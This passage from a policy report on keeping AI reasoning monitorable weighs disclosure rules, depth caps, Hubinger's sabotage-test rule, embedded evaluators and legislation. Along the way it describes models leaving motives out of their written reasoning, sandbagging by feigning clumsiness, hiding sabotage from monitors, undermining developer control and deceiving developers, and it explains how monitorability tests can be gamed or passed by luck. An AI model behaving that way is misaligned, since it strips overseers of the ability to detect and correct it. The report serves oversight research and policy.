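Latent reasoning resembles the bankers' private phones, because it would be a fast, unrecorded channel alongside a slower, recorded one. A regulator could detect it more easily, because the developer has to build the loop into the model's architecture, and an inspector with access to the design could calculate the opaque serial depth. Bank employees, by contrast, chose their own apps, often against company policy. But investigators would have more trouble recovering latent reasoning, because it never exists as words, while a banker's message may survive on someone's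 phone.

An inspector would also miss a model that leaves things out of its text without any change in design, as Astra did on some tests. Like a trucker's old paper log, a chain of thought is written by the one whose conduct is in question. The electronic device solved that problem by taking its data from the engine. The nearest AI equivalents are action logs, which do not record motives, and probes, which mainly find what researchers have trained them to find. The comparison with paper logs slightly understates how reliable the chain of thought is, because a model often needs its text to do the job, whereas drivers gained nothing from an honest log.

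The truckers' speeding shows what can happen when a rule measures only part of what matters. A developer required to reach a certain monitorability score could train its models to mention the kinds of hints and shortcuts used in the tests, while the models became less informative about everything else. Police and crash statistics revealed the truckers' speeding, but nobody has equivalent statistics for the intentions that models don't write down.

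**Whether the burden falls over time.** Chips solved the speed problem for market access checks because they made the checks faster without speeding up naked access. Faster AI chips would speed up both readable and latent reasoning. If chips became ten times as fast, cutting a model's reasoning from 5,000 tokens to 1,000 would save the customer about 7 seconds instead of 74, and fewer customers would care, but a developer in a race would still gain by using latent reasoning. Developers might also use the extra speed for longer reasoning, much as growing volume outweighed the fall in the Consolidated Audit Trail's cost per record.

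The closest equivalent to a faster check is training that removes unnecessary words from a model's reasoning and keeps the informative ones. ThinkPrune, one of the methods that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, nearly did this in one small model, but its fivefold saving is far smaller than the thousandfold saving claimed for market access checks.

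## Disclosure and outside verification

Outsiders could not check Pachocki's rough figure for Astra's depth. Disclosure rules could let them check such figures without restricting what developers may build. Several groups have proposed what developers should report, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. But no US or EU law requires developers to publish how much of a model's reasoning is readable.

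### What Redwood Research wants companies to report

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models, meaning the longest computation a model can do without writing anything readable. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes a company never intends to sell. Internal models can also do damage, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and a design is easier to abandon before a company has built a product on it.

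Approximate figures would be enough. A company could report the depth of a typical model and of its deepest model in regular use as multiples of the depth of a named open-weight model. If OpenAI had done this for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, outsiders would know roughly how much depth it had added.

The company would have to use the same method for both models, because any calculation gives only an upper limit on depth, and a cleverer calculation lowers that limit. Suppose a simple count gives 15,000 for the company's model and 10,000 for the open-weight one, a ratio of 1.5. If the company found a shortcut that cut its own figure to 10,000 and didn't apply it to the other model, the two would look equally deep.

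Measuring depth also misses some hidden channels. Agents could pass one another stored internal numbers instead of written messages. This might add little depth, but investigators would have nothing to read. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate or share memories in this way.

A model can become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to its design, so under the proposal companies would also publish what they know about how monitorability varies with design and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check whether companies had described them accurately, run their own experiments and report to the public, perhaps every six months.

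Redwood Research suggests stress tests in which a model is given an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. Testers first tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the instructions, and finally train the model to hide what it is doing. Without this training, a model could sandbag by pretending to be bad at hiding.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on designs that allow much more latent reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies such designs, what test results would show that monitoring still works, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also state roughly how much computing power and how many researchers the company devotes to these designs. OpenAI's vague promise in Astra's system card falls well short of this.

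### Checking depth without seeing the design

An evaluator could verify a model's depth by inspecting its design, but companies guard their designs closely. Redwood Research thinks interviewing employees and giving them a way to blow the whistle to the evaluator could be enough.

The proposal doesn't set out a procedure, but one might work like this. A company states that none of its covered models is more than twice as deep as a certain open-weight model. The evaluator picks several engineers, interviews them separately, and asks whether the statement is true and whether the company has left out any models. The engineers can answer yes or no without explaining how anything works. If an engineer later learns the statement was false, they can contact the evaluator directly.

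A false statement would last only if everyone who knew the truth stayed quiet. If ten engineers knew it and each had a 20% chance of revealing it, the chance that all ten would stay quiet is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. In the game with five firms, secretly dropping readable reasoning stopped being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reached one in eight, so even one engineer with a 20% chance of revealing the truth would be enough to deter it.

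Real companies might gain much more from cheating than the firms in the game do. Their employees also have shared reasons to stay silent, such as owning company stock or fearing for their jobs, and a company could limit how many of them know. Still, it would be hard to hide the design of a large model from everyone who trains and runs it.

Interviews are a good way to learn about depth because engineers choose it deliberately. They are much less useful for finding accidents, such as when Anthropic exposed reasoning to its graders without its own staff noticing. An evaluator would have had to look at the training data to find that.

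### What developers already publish

The industry had accepted some of these ideas before Astra. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommends that developers publish monitorability scores and use them to guide design and training. It also recommends that they avoid training reasoning to "look nice" and prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers.

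The last two norms apply only "all else equal", and the Forum notes that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. The Forum doesn't ask for outside checks, and it declines to recommend publishing raw chains of thought, because developers might then tidy them up for the public. OpenAI could therefore use recurrent depth in Astra without clearly breaking the norms of its own industry body.

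In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the tests it uses to measure monitorability, along with the code for scoring them. It left out tests that rely on private or restricted data (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). OpenAI also promised to report results for future leading models for as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. Under that condition, it could stop reporting if it decided to stop relying on readable reasoning, which is when the public would most want to see the scores.

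The release also shows why outsiders need more than the final scores. In OpenAI's intervention tests, a model answers each question 30 times with a hint and 30 times without one. The original method kept every question on which the hint seemed to have an effect. But a hint with no effect will seem to have one almost half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses points for missing an effect that didn't exist. The new method uses 60% of the answers to decide whether the hint has an effect and the other 40% to calculate the score.

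This correction removed an apparent decline in monitorability during one large training run. Scores on a sandbagging test had seemed to fall because the model had mostly stopped responding to the test's hints, which left too few real cases of sandbagging to score. Someone who saw only the published scores would have concluded that the model was learning to hide its sandbagging.

A common reporting standard would make such scores easier to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026, proposed four indicators and asked developers to give outsiders access to raw reasoning. In November, Davies and Bearman (2026) published an updated version that counts this access as a fifth indicator and adds details of the model's design. The researchers drew the five from 21 candidates, which they had scored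 on criteria such as how much each would reveal and whether outsiders could verify it.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Access and design | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders only | The model no longer needs written reasoning |
| Naturalness | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 | The reasoning is drifting away from ordinary language |
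| Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test | The reasoning doesn't reflect what the model did |
| Detection | Share of harmful acts that the monitoring system misses | The monitor is too weak, or the model evades it |
| Uplift | Monitor's results with and without the reasoning | Reading the reasoning no longer helps |

Researchers need several tests of faithfulness because reasoning can mislead in different ways. Besides adding hints, they can alter part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, which shows whether the model was using the text. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, it may have been storing information in the exact wording, where a reader would not see it.

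Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three received full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. A partial mark usually means the company tested only one area, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave a summary instead of the data.

Davies and Bearman are too generous in concluding that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. By their own marking, four of the five have not been fully reported by any developer. But developers have come close on some of them. Google DeepMind reports legibility as the paper recommends. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

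OpenAI reported a large drop in monitorability for Astra, and Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models. The two companies use different tests and definitions, so outsiders can't tell from these reports which model is harder to monitor.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically so that people can trace problems later. Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't list a model's reasoning among the things to log. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

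Under separate duties that began in August 2025, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the model's architecture and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The office could use the documentation to estimate the opaque serial depth of a model on the European market, but the law doesn't require it to do so or to publish the result.

Developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories send the AI Office a model report that describes the model's design and training in general terms and assesses its risks. Constantin writes that the code turns the 2025 position paper's request for reports on monitorability into a filing with the AI Office. This is a slight overstatement, because the code mentions transparent reasoning only as an example of a safety measure and doesn't require a monitorability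 score. But signatories must give some independent evaluators access to any chains of thought their most capable released models produce.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new leading model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law doesn't mention readable reasoning, but it does require developers to report a model that deceives them, outside a test, to get around their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would often need to read the model's reasoning to recognise this deception, so a company whose models were harder to monitor might report fewer incidents.

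SB 53 could protect readable reasoning if a developer chose to put a minimum level of monitorability in its framework. The developer would then have to meet that minimum, and the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law also protects certain safety staff who report dangers to the authorities or their managers. It doesn't specifically protect engineers who talk to an outside evaluator, so Redwood Research's whistleblowing channel would need the company to promise that protection.

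New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it covers safety frameworks and incidents but not readable reasoning. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than SB 53's.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine both its procedures and its models during development.

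Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admits that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that no other organisation uses its coding tool, Claude Code, on a larger scale than Accenture. These business ties give Accenture a reason to be lenient. Anthropic would prefer funding from a common pool or from government, but neither exists yet.

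METR is more independent. It took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

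These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. When three METR researchers reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), they had to rely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely, although it didn't remove anything from the review.

Deeper access can teach an outside evaluator a lot, but little of it may reach the public. For METR's latest assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

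METR was still free to disagree with Anthropic in public and to explain which important evidence it had to leave out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

A committee of Britain's House of Commons has asked to see that evidence. On 4 December Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted assessment, and its chair asked again the same day. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish the material but argues that the company could still share it confidentially. Byrne is right that a company can withhold material from rivals without withholding it from legislators, although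 each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

OpenAI followed in November with a more limited programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the programme itself, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

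The work is also brief. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Their findings on detection could provide the first inside check of OpenAI's claims about monitorability since Astra. Apollo Research may also explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work.

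On-site evaluators would also be well placed to verify opaque serial depth. METR has already interviewed Anthropic employees about how fast the company's models are improving, and it could ask similar questions about the models' design.

### A standards body like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body could require every developer to use the same tests, and it could pay evaluators from a common pool so that none depended on one company.

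FINRA has power because most brokers that deal with the public must join it, and it can fine or expel them. A voluntary AI body would have no such power, and a developer that disliked its findings could leave. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Someone must also set measurement standards, decide who is responsible for what, and require companies to fix the faults that testers find.

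In US securities regulation, FINRA reportedly kept penalising firms for unrecorded staff messages after the SEC lost interest, so a body like FINRA may be steadier than a government agency whose leaders change. But the Consolidated Audit Trail, which FINRA helps govern, shows that members with the most votes can shift costs onto others. If the largest developers controlled an AI standards body, they could define readable reasoning so loosely that all their own models passed, or require tests that smaller rivals couldn't afford.

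### Trade secrets, gaming and rivals

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Rivals could train their own models on raw reasoning, and Anthropic has warned that information about its designs carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". These are reasons to show such material only to trusted evaluators, as Davies and Bearman recommend, but weak reasons to withhold a model's depth. A 100-layer model that runs 40 of its layers three times is about as deep as an ordinary model with 180 layers of the same width, so a rival that saw only the depth couldn't tell which one a company had built.

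Gaming like the truckers' speeding is harder to prevent. Partly for this reason, Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests. They argue that if a developer gamed one indicator, that indicator would look inconsistent with the others. But a developer that can choose its own tests can choose easy ones, and outsiders can't compare companies that choose different tests. It would be better to combine public tests that every developer uses with private ones that evaluators write and regularly replace. Redwood Research's stress tests would also be difficult to game, because the testers train the model to hide its reasoning.

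Disclosure could also speed up the race it is meant to slow. If a company reported that its newest prototype was five times as deep as its last model and much more capable, rivals would learn that extra depth was worth pursuing. They would learn this even earlier if the company reported a sudden increase in the number of researchers working on latent designs. Redwood Research accepts that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest in seeing how they weigh performance against monitorability justifies it.

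Secrecy can cause a race too, as Pachocki feared when reports about Astra spread. A verified figure showing a small increase in depth would have been more reassuring than a post on X. Disclosure is therefore likely to calm competitors when a company is showing restraint and alarm them when it isn't. One compromise would be to publish the depth of released models immediately and let evaluators withhold information about prototypes for six months. This would delay the warning to the public, but it would also keep the information from the company's rivals for longer.

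Even prompt and honest disclosure may not change what a company does. OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability in detail and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. Requiring developers to publish their scores a few weeks before release would give customers and officials time to object, but a company could ignore their objections unless a regulator had the power to delay the release.

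## Banning designs or setting a required level of monitorability

A developer can comply with every disclosure rule and still release a model that nobody can monitor. A binding limit would prevent this, and it could take two forms. A design rule forbids or limits certain architectures, such as those that let a model reason at length without writing the reasoning down. An outcome rule allows any architecture as long as a monitor would still catch serious misbehaviour.

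### A cap on hidden computation

The simplest design rule would cap opaque serial depth. In Redwood Research's formula, each layer of a large model adds about 86 operations, so a cap of 20,000 would allow 232 layers in a row. A 100-layer model could run a block of 40 of its layers four times (220 layers in total) but not five (260). All existing open-weight models that reason in text would fall within the cap, while a model that fed its internal state back for 1,000 steps would far exceed it.

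A regulator could instead forbid designs whose hidden chain of computation keeps growing as the model works. Doubling the length of the text doubles this chain in a model that feeds its internal state back at every step, but adds only one operation per layer in an ordinary model. This rule sets no numerical limit for companies to bargain over. But a developer could get around it by fixing the number of loops at 2,500, so a regulator would probably want a cap as well.

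A company would know whether a design complied with a limit on depth before it spent anything on training. But depth is only a rough guide to danger, because a deep model may still write down everything a monitor needs, and a shallow one may leave out the incriminating parts of its reasoning or write text that nobody can follow.

### Hubinger's outcome rule

In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a limit based on results. Companies publish reports on the risk that their models will act against them. Hubinger thinks the most important argument in these reports is that current models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. That argument depends heavily on readable reasoning, because models still struggle to plan difficult sabotage without writing about it. He thinks latent reasoning and training on the content of the reasoning are bad almost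 entirely because they would make sabotage easier to hide.

Hubinger therefore suggests testing for that directly. As in Redwood Research's stress tests, the model gets an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, while a second model of similar ability monitors it for anything suspicious. The company may use the model internally only if the model can't complete the harmful job unnoticed, even when testers try hard to bring out its abilities. The test measures the model's ability to fool the monitor, not its willingness to do so. The monitor may use any method the company uses in practice, including reading the model's internal numbers.

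People who disagree about readable reasoning could all accept a required level of monitorability. Someone who believes that researchers will soon be able to read a model's internal numbers can prove it by building a model that reasons in those numbers and still meets the requirement. A company whose model fails can improve its monitor or undo the change that made the model harder to monitor. If written reasoning stops being informative whatever developers do, the rule pushes them towards other methods. Hubinger would start with something weaker than a ban, such as a joint statement from the companies or a reporting requirement.

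The hardest part is deciding how much effort testers should put into getting the model to evade the monitor. If they only give it instructions, it may evade the monitor less well than it could. If they train it against the monitor for long enough, it might learn to beat a monitor that would work well in practice. Hubinger expected models at the time to fail even after such training, but thinks this test would be too strict in the long run. Testers should apply about as much pressure as the model is likely to face in real training. For example, if a company exposed the reasoning to its graders in 8% of training episodes, as Anthropic did by accident, testers should expose it about as often.

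A model can also pass a monitorability test by luck, especially if the test is short or the company can repeat it. Suppose a model evades the monitor in 2% of attempts, and the rule requires the monitor to catch it in all of 100 attempts. The model has a 13% chance of passing. If the company tests five slightly different versions, each with the same 2% evasion rate, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. With 500 attempts per test, a single version's chance of passing falls to 0.004%. A regulator would therefore need to require long tests and count failed tests as well as successful ones.

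Even a convincing pass means little if, as in the Hugging Face attack, the company doesn't use the monitor everywhere it runs the model.

### Deciding before a model exists

One critic replied that Hubinger's rule would be better than no commitment, but that developers should also agree not to train models with extensive latent reasoning. The critic's main reason is that a company finds it much harder to give up a finished model than a plan. By the time of the tests, staff have put months of work into the model and have strong incentives to release it. People can also argue about whether the testers tried hard enough, or whether an improved monitor is now good enough. Changing the architecture means training the model again at enormous expense, so the critic expects companies to settle for half-measures, such as a little extra training to raise the score. Companies would also face the same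 dispute over every new model.

Second, the critic argues that tests, like probes, cover only the misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for. A latent model could pass every test and still leave investigators without the unexpected evidence that written reasoning provides. The critic also suggests that latent reasoning may make models more likely to scheme against their developers, a tendency that a test of ability would not measure.

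The third argument is that the damage may build up slowly. A new architecture might improve the first model's ability to reason without words only slightly, but it might make that ability grow faster with each generation. In a hypothetical example, the ability doubles with each generation of an ordinary design and triples with each generation of a latent one.

| Generation | No-CoT time horizon, ordinary design | No-CoT time horizon, latent design |
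|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 40 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 4 | 80 minutes | 270 minutes |

If researchers can't be confident about differences smaller than threefold, they won't be sure of the problem until the fourth generation. By then the company may have built its software and training methods around the new design.

Hubinger answered that it is easier to get a technique removed from the next model once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring than to stop it before such evidence exists. The critic agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would come in time. The critic thought the best time to act is before companies have invested heavily in latent designs and while politicians are paying attention.

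Experience so far supports each of them on a different point. Looping more than doubled the no-CoT time horizon of Thinking Machines Lab's small research model, so researchers can detect at least some of the harm early and cheaply. This makes the slow-damage argument less worrying, though looping could also make the time horizon grow faster. But OpenAI's decision to release Astra suggests that the critic is probably right about finished models.

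The two rules work well together. A generous cap on depth would stop a developer from building a model that can plan for hours without writing, and outcome tests would apply to models below the cap. The critic argues that adding a design rule would reduce reliance on the tests and give researchers more time to learn to read internal numbers. A regulator could also let a company exceed the cap if smaller models with the same design had passed the tests. The regulator could then use Hubinger's evidence before the company had an expensive model to defend.

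### How Astra would have fared

Astra is a useful test case because it has modest looping but was much harder to monitor than its predecessor. Whether it would have passed depends on the details of the rule.

| Possible rule | Would Astra have passed? |
|---|---|
| No looping | No |
| Depth no more than twice GPT-4's | Yes, if Pachocki's figure is right |
| Hidden computation may not keep growing with the text | Almost certainly |
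| A monitor that sees everything must catch sabotage | Yes with OpenAI's specialised monitor, less clearly with its production system |
| A monitor must catch deliberate failure on tests | No |
| Reasoning must be as informative as the previous model's | No |

A reasonable cap on depth would have done nothing about Astra's decline in monitorability, because much of it came from shorter reasoning and greater control over the wording of that reasoning. A ban on all looping would have blocked the model, but OpenAI could probably have released an unlooped version with many of the same problems. Design rules are less suited to reversing a decline like Astra's than to preventing a later model with far more latent reasoning.

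Outcome rules could have blocked Astra, but only if they covered behaviour that monitoring missed. Hubinger's proposal focuses on sabotage, where monitoring of actions worked well. A rule that covered deliberate failure would have been much stricter. It might also have blocked GPT-5.6 Sol, because the first layer of OpenAI's production system missed nearly all of that model's deliberate failures on one test too.

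Deliberate failure also threatens the outcome test. A model passes Hubinger's test if it cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, so it could pass by pretending to be clumsy. A company that relied on instructions alone, without training the model on the sabotage tasks, could not put much trust in a pass.

### The size of the tax

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) describes three ways to coordinate on a limit: voluntary agreements between companies, national laws and international agreements. It argues that the right choice depends on how the monitorability tax on developers compares with the benefit to society. Companies might keep a voluntary agreement if the tax is low, but if it is high, a government would have to force them to accept the limit and might need other governments to do the same so that research didn't move abroad.

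In the game with five firms, a firm that drops readable reasoning alone gains 12 but ends up only 2 better off after its own losses. An expected penalty slightly above 2 would deter it, and bad publicity might be enough. If the gain were 40, the firm would end up 30 better off, and only an expected penalty above 30 would deter it. The five firms together would also be 14 better off when the first one dropped readable reasoning, so the case for a limit would rest on harm to people outside the industry.

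Nobody knows how large the tax will become. Delaney, Guest and Araujo informally asked some technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI could match humans at most work. The median answer was ten times, but the answers varied enormously. One of the three guessed that companies would abandon readable reasoning if latent reasoning were more than about three times as efficient. Published latent designs are not close to that yet. The looping in Z.ai's GLM-5.4, for instance, probably increases the computation needed for each answer.

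A limit that held for a while and then collapsed could also do harm. If latent reasoning turned out to be ten times as efficient, developers might suddenly apply all their computing power to designs they had never used at scale, and their models could improve faster than anyone was ready for. This risk is greater with a design rule, which keeps latent models off the market until someone lifts it, than with an outcome rule, which could let developers adopt them gradually as monitors improved.

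Delaney and colleagues recommend that, whatever the tax turns out to be, governments prepare ways to verify compliance before they need them, and outside researchers work on monitoring the next generation of architectures in case the limits fail.

### Promises between competitors

Several OpenAI employees called for a joint commitment during the argument over Astra. Jasmine Wang wanted companies to agree on a standard to avoid neuralese. Korbak, then still at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading developer trained an unmonitorable model at full scale would be one of the darkest days in AI so far, and hoped companies would commit to preventing it. Companies were already talking to one another about safety. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been working together for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate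 on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

Antitrust law makes such a commitment risky in the United States. Competitors may not agree to restrict competition unreasonably, even out of concern for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. If five AI developers agreed not to use a cheaper architecture, a customer or a smaller rival could argue that they had agreed to keep prices up. Since courts look mainly at the effect on competition, the developers would do better to argue that a common standard gives customers a more trustworthy product than that it protects the public.

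Requiring a level of monitorability is probably safer legally than banning designs, because companies could still compete to find the cheapest design that passed. Companies could also make promises independently, but a promise that applies only while rivals keep the same one starts to look like an agreement. Congress could remove most of the legal risk by exempting such agreements from antitrust law or by imposing the limit itself.

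On 29 September 2026, after Astra's release, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a broader commitment in an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December the companies added deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

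None of these deadlines mentions readable reasoning or model design, and apparently no company has signed a commitment specifically about monitorability. The January standards are an obvious place for one. But each company writes its own standards, so one could require its monitors to catch nearly all sabotage while another set no figure. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

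### Three bills in Congress

Pachocki wants companies' safety commitments to become widely mandated standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Three proposals in Congress could provide the legal power to require such standards, although none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

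| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or external use |

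The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Without binding standards, the regulator might struggle to enforce a general monitorability requirement, though it could still block an individual model it considered dangerous.

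Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Its licensing system would be a natural point for a regulator to require either a cap on depth or a passing score. But a requirement that applied only at release would come too late for models already in internal use, such as the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Hubinger's proposal because it covers internal use. Government evaluators could run sabotage tests while a model was still inside the company, and the Commerce Secretary could stop its release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, to limit the "inputs to the development" of leading models, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. The center might use the oversight power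 to set a monitorability standard. A cap on depth might need clearer wording in the act, because a model's number of loops may not count as an input to development.

The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, are still consulting experts on the text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take 18 months. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured, the length of task that models can do without written reasoning would nearly triple in those 18 months. A cap on depth would still be useful after such a delay, but developers might already be unable to meet a monitorability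 standard written for today's models.

### Chinese and open-weight models

A US law could cover foreign models sold in the United States, which would stop foreign companies from gaining an advantage there by dropping readable reasoning. It would not cover sales elsewhere or models that a foreign company used only internally. American developers could argue that the law was helping their rivals, especially if readable reasoning was much less efficient.

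Chinese developers have already made this choice both ways. DeepSeek accepted slightly lower performance to keep R1's reasoning in one language, while Z.ai adopted looping in GLM-5.4. A cap would not necessarily exclude even GLM-5.4, which runs 106 layers per token. By the rough formula above, that gives a depth of about 9,000, less than half of a 20,000 cap. China and the United States could therefore agree on such a limit without giving up their current models.

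Both governments would have selfish reasons to agree, since neither wants its own companies to build systems whose failures can't be investigated. The agreement would also require less of countries than the one sought by Team Human, a campaign described by Hiscott and Hendrycks that wants them to slow AI development as a whole. Verification would be the main obstacle. Redwood Research's interviews would be hard to conduct across borders, because a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to an American inspector would take a far greater risk than someone reporting their employer to METR. American companies would also be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors question their staff.

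Open-weight models are easier to inspect because anyone who downloads one can calculate its depth, so checking compliance with a design rule requires no interviews. But they are harder to control, because users can change them and nobody can recall the copies if a problem appears later. Users of Geiping and colleagues' looped model can choose the number of rounds, so a cap on depth would have to apply to the largest number of rounds at which a model works well, not to the developer's recommended setting.

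An outcome rule fits open-weight models badly because it requires regulators to assess a model together with its monitor, and a person who downloads the model doesn't have to run one. If regulators tested such models without a monitor, every model capable of serious sabotage would fail, however readable its reasoning. Testing them with a monitor would assume a safeguard that many users would not have. For these models, a cap on depth would at least ensure that anyone who wanted to monitor a long task had something to read.

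## Procurement, liability and research funding

A binding limit on hidden reasoning would need a new law or an agreement between rivals. Governments could instead leave the choice of design to developers and make readable reasoning more attractive to them through procurement, liability rules and research funding.

To compare these measures, suppose a developer sells $20 billion of AI services a year and spends $10 billion on the computing behind them. If dropping readable reasoning cut that computing bill by 5%, which is only an assumption, the developer would save $500 million a year. If latent reasoning were ten times as efficient, the median guess in the informal survey by Delaney and colleagues, it would save $9 billion a year.

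### What OpenAI already pays

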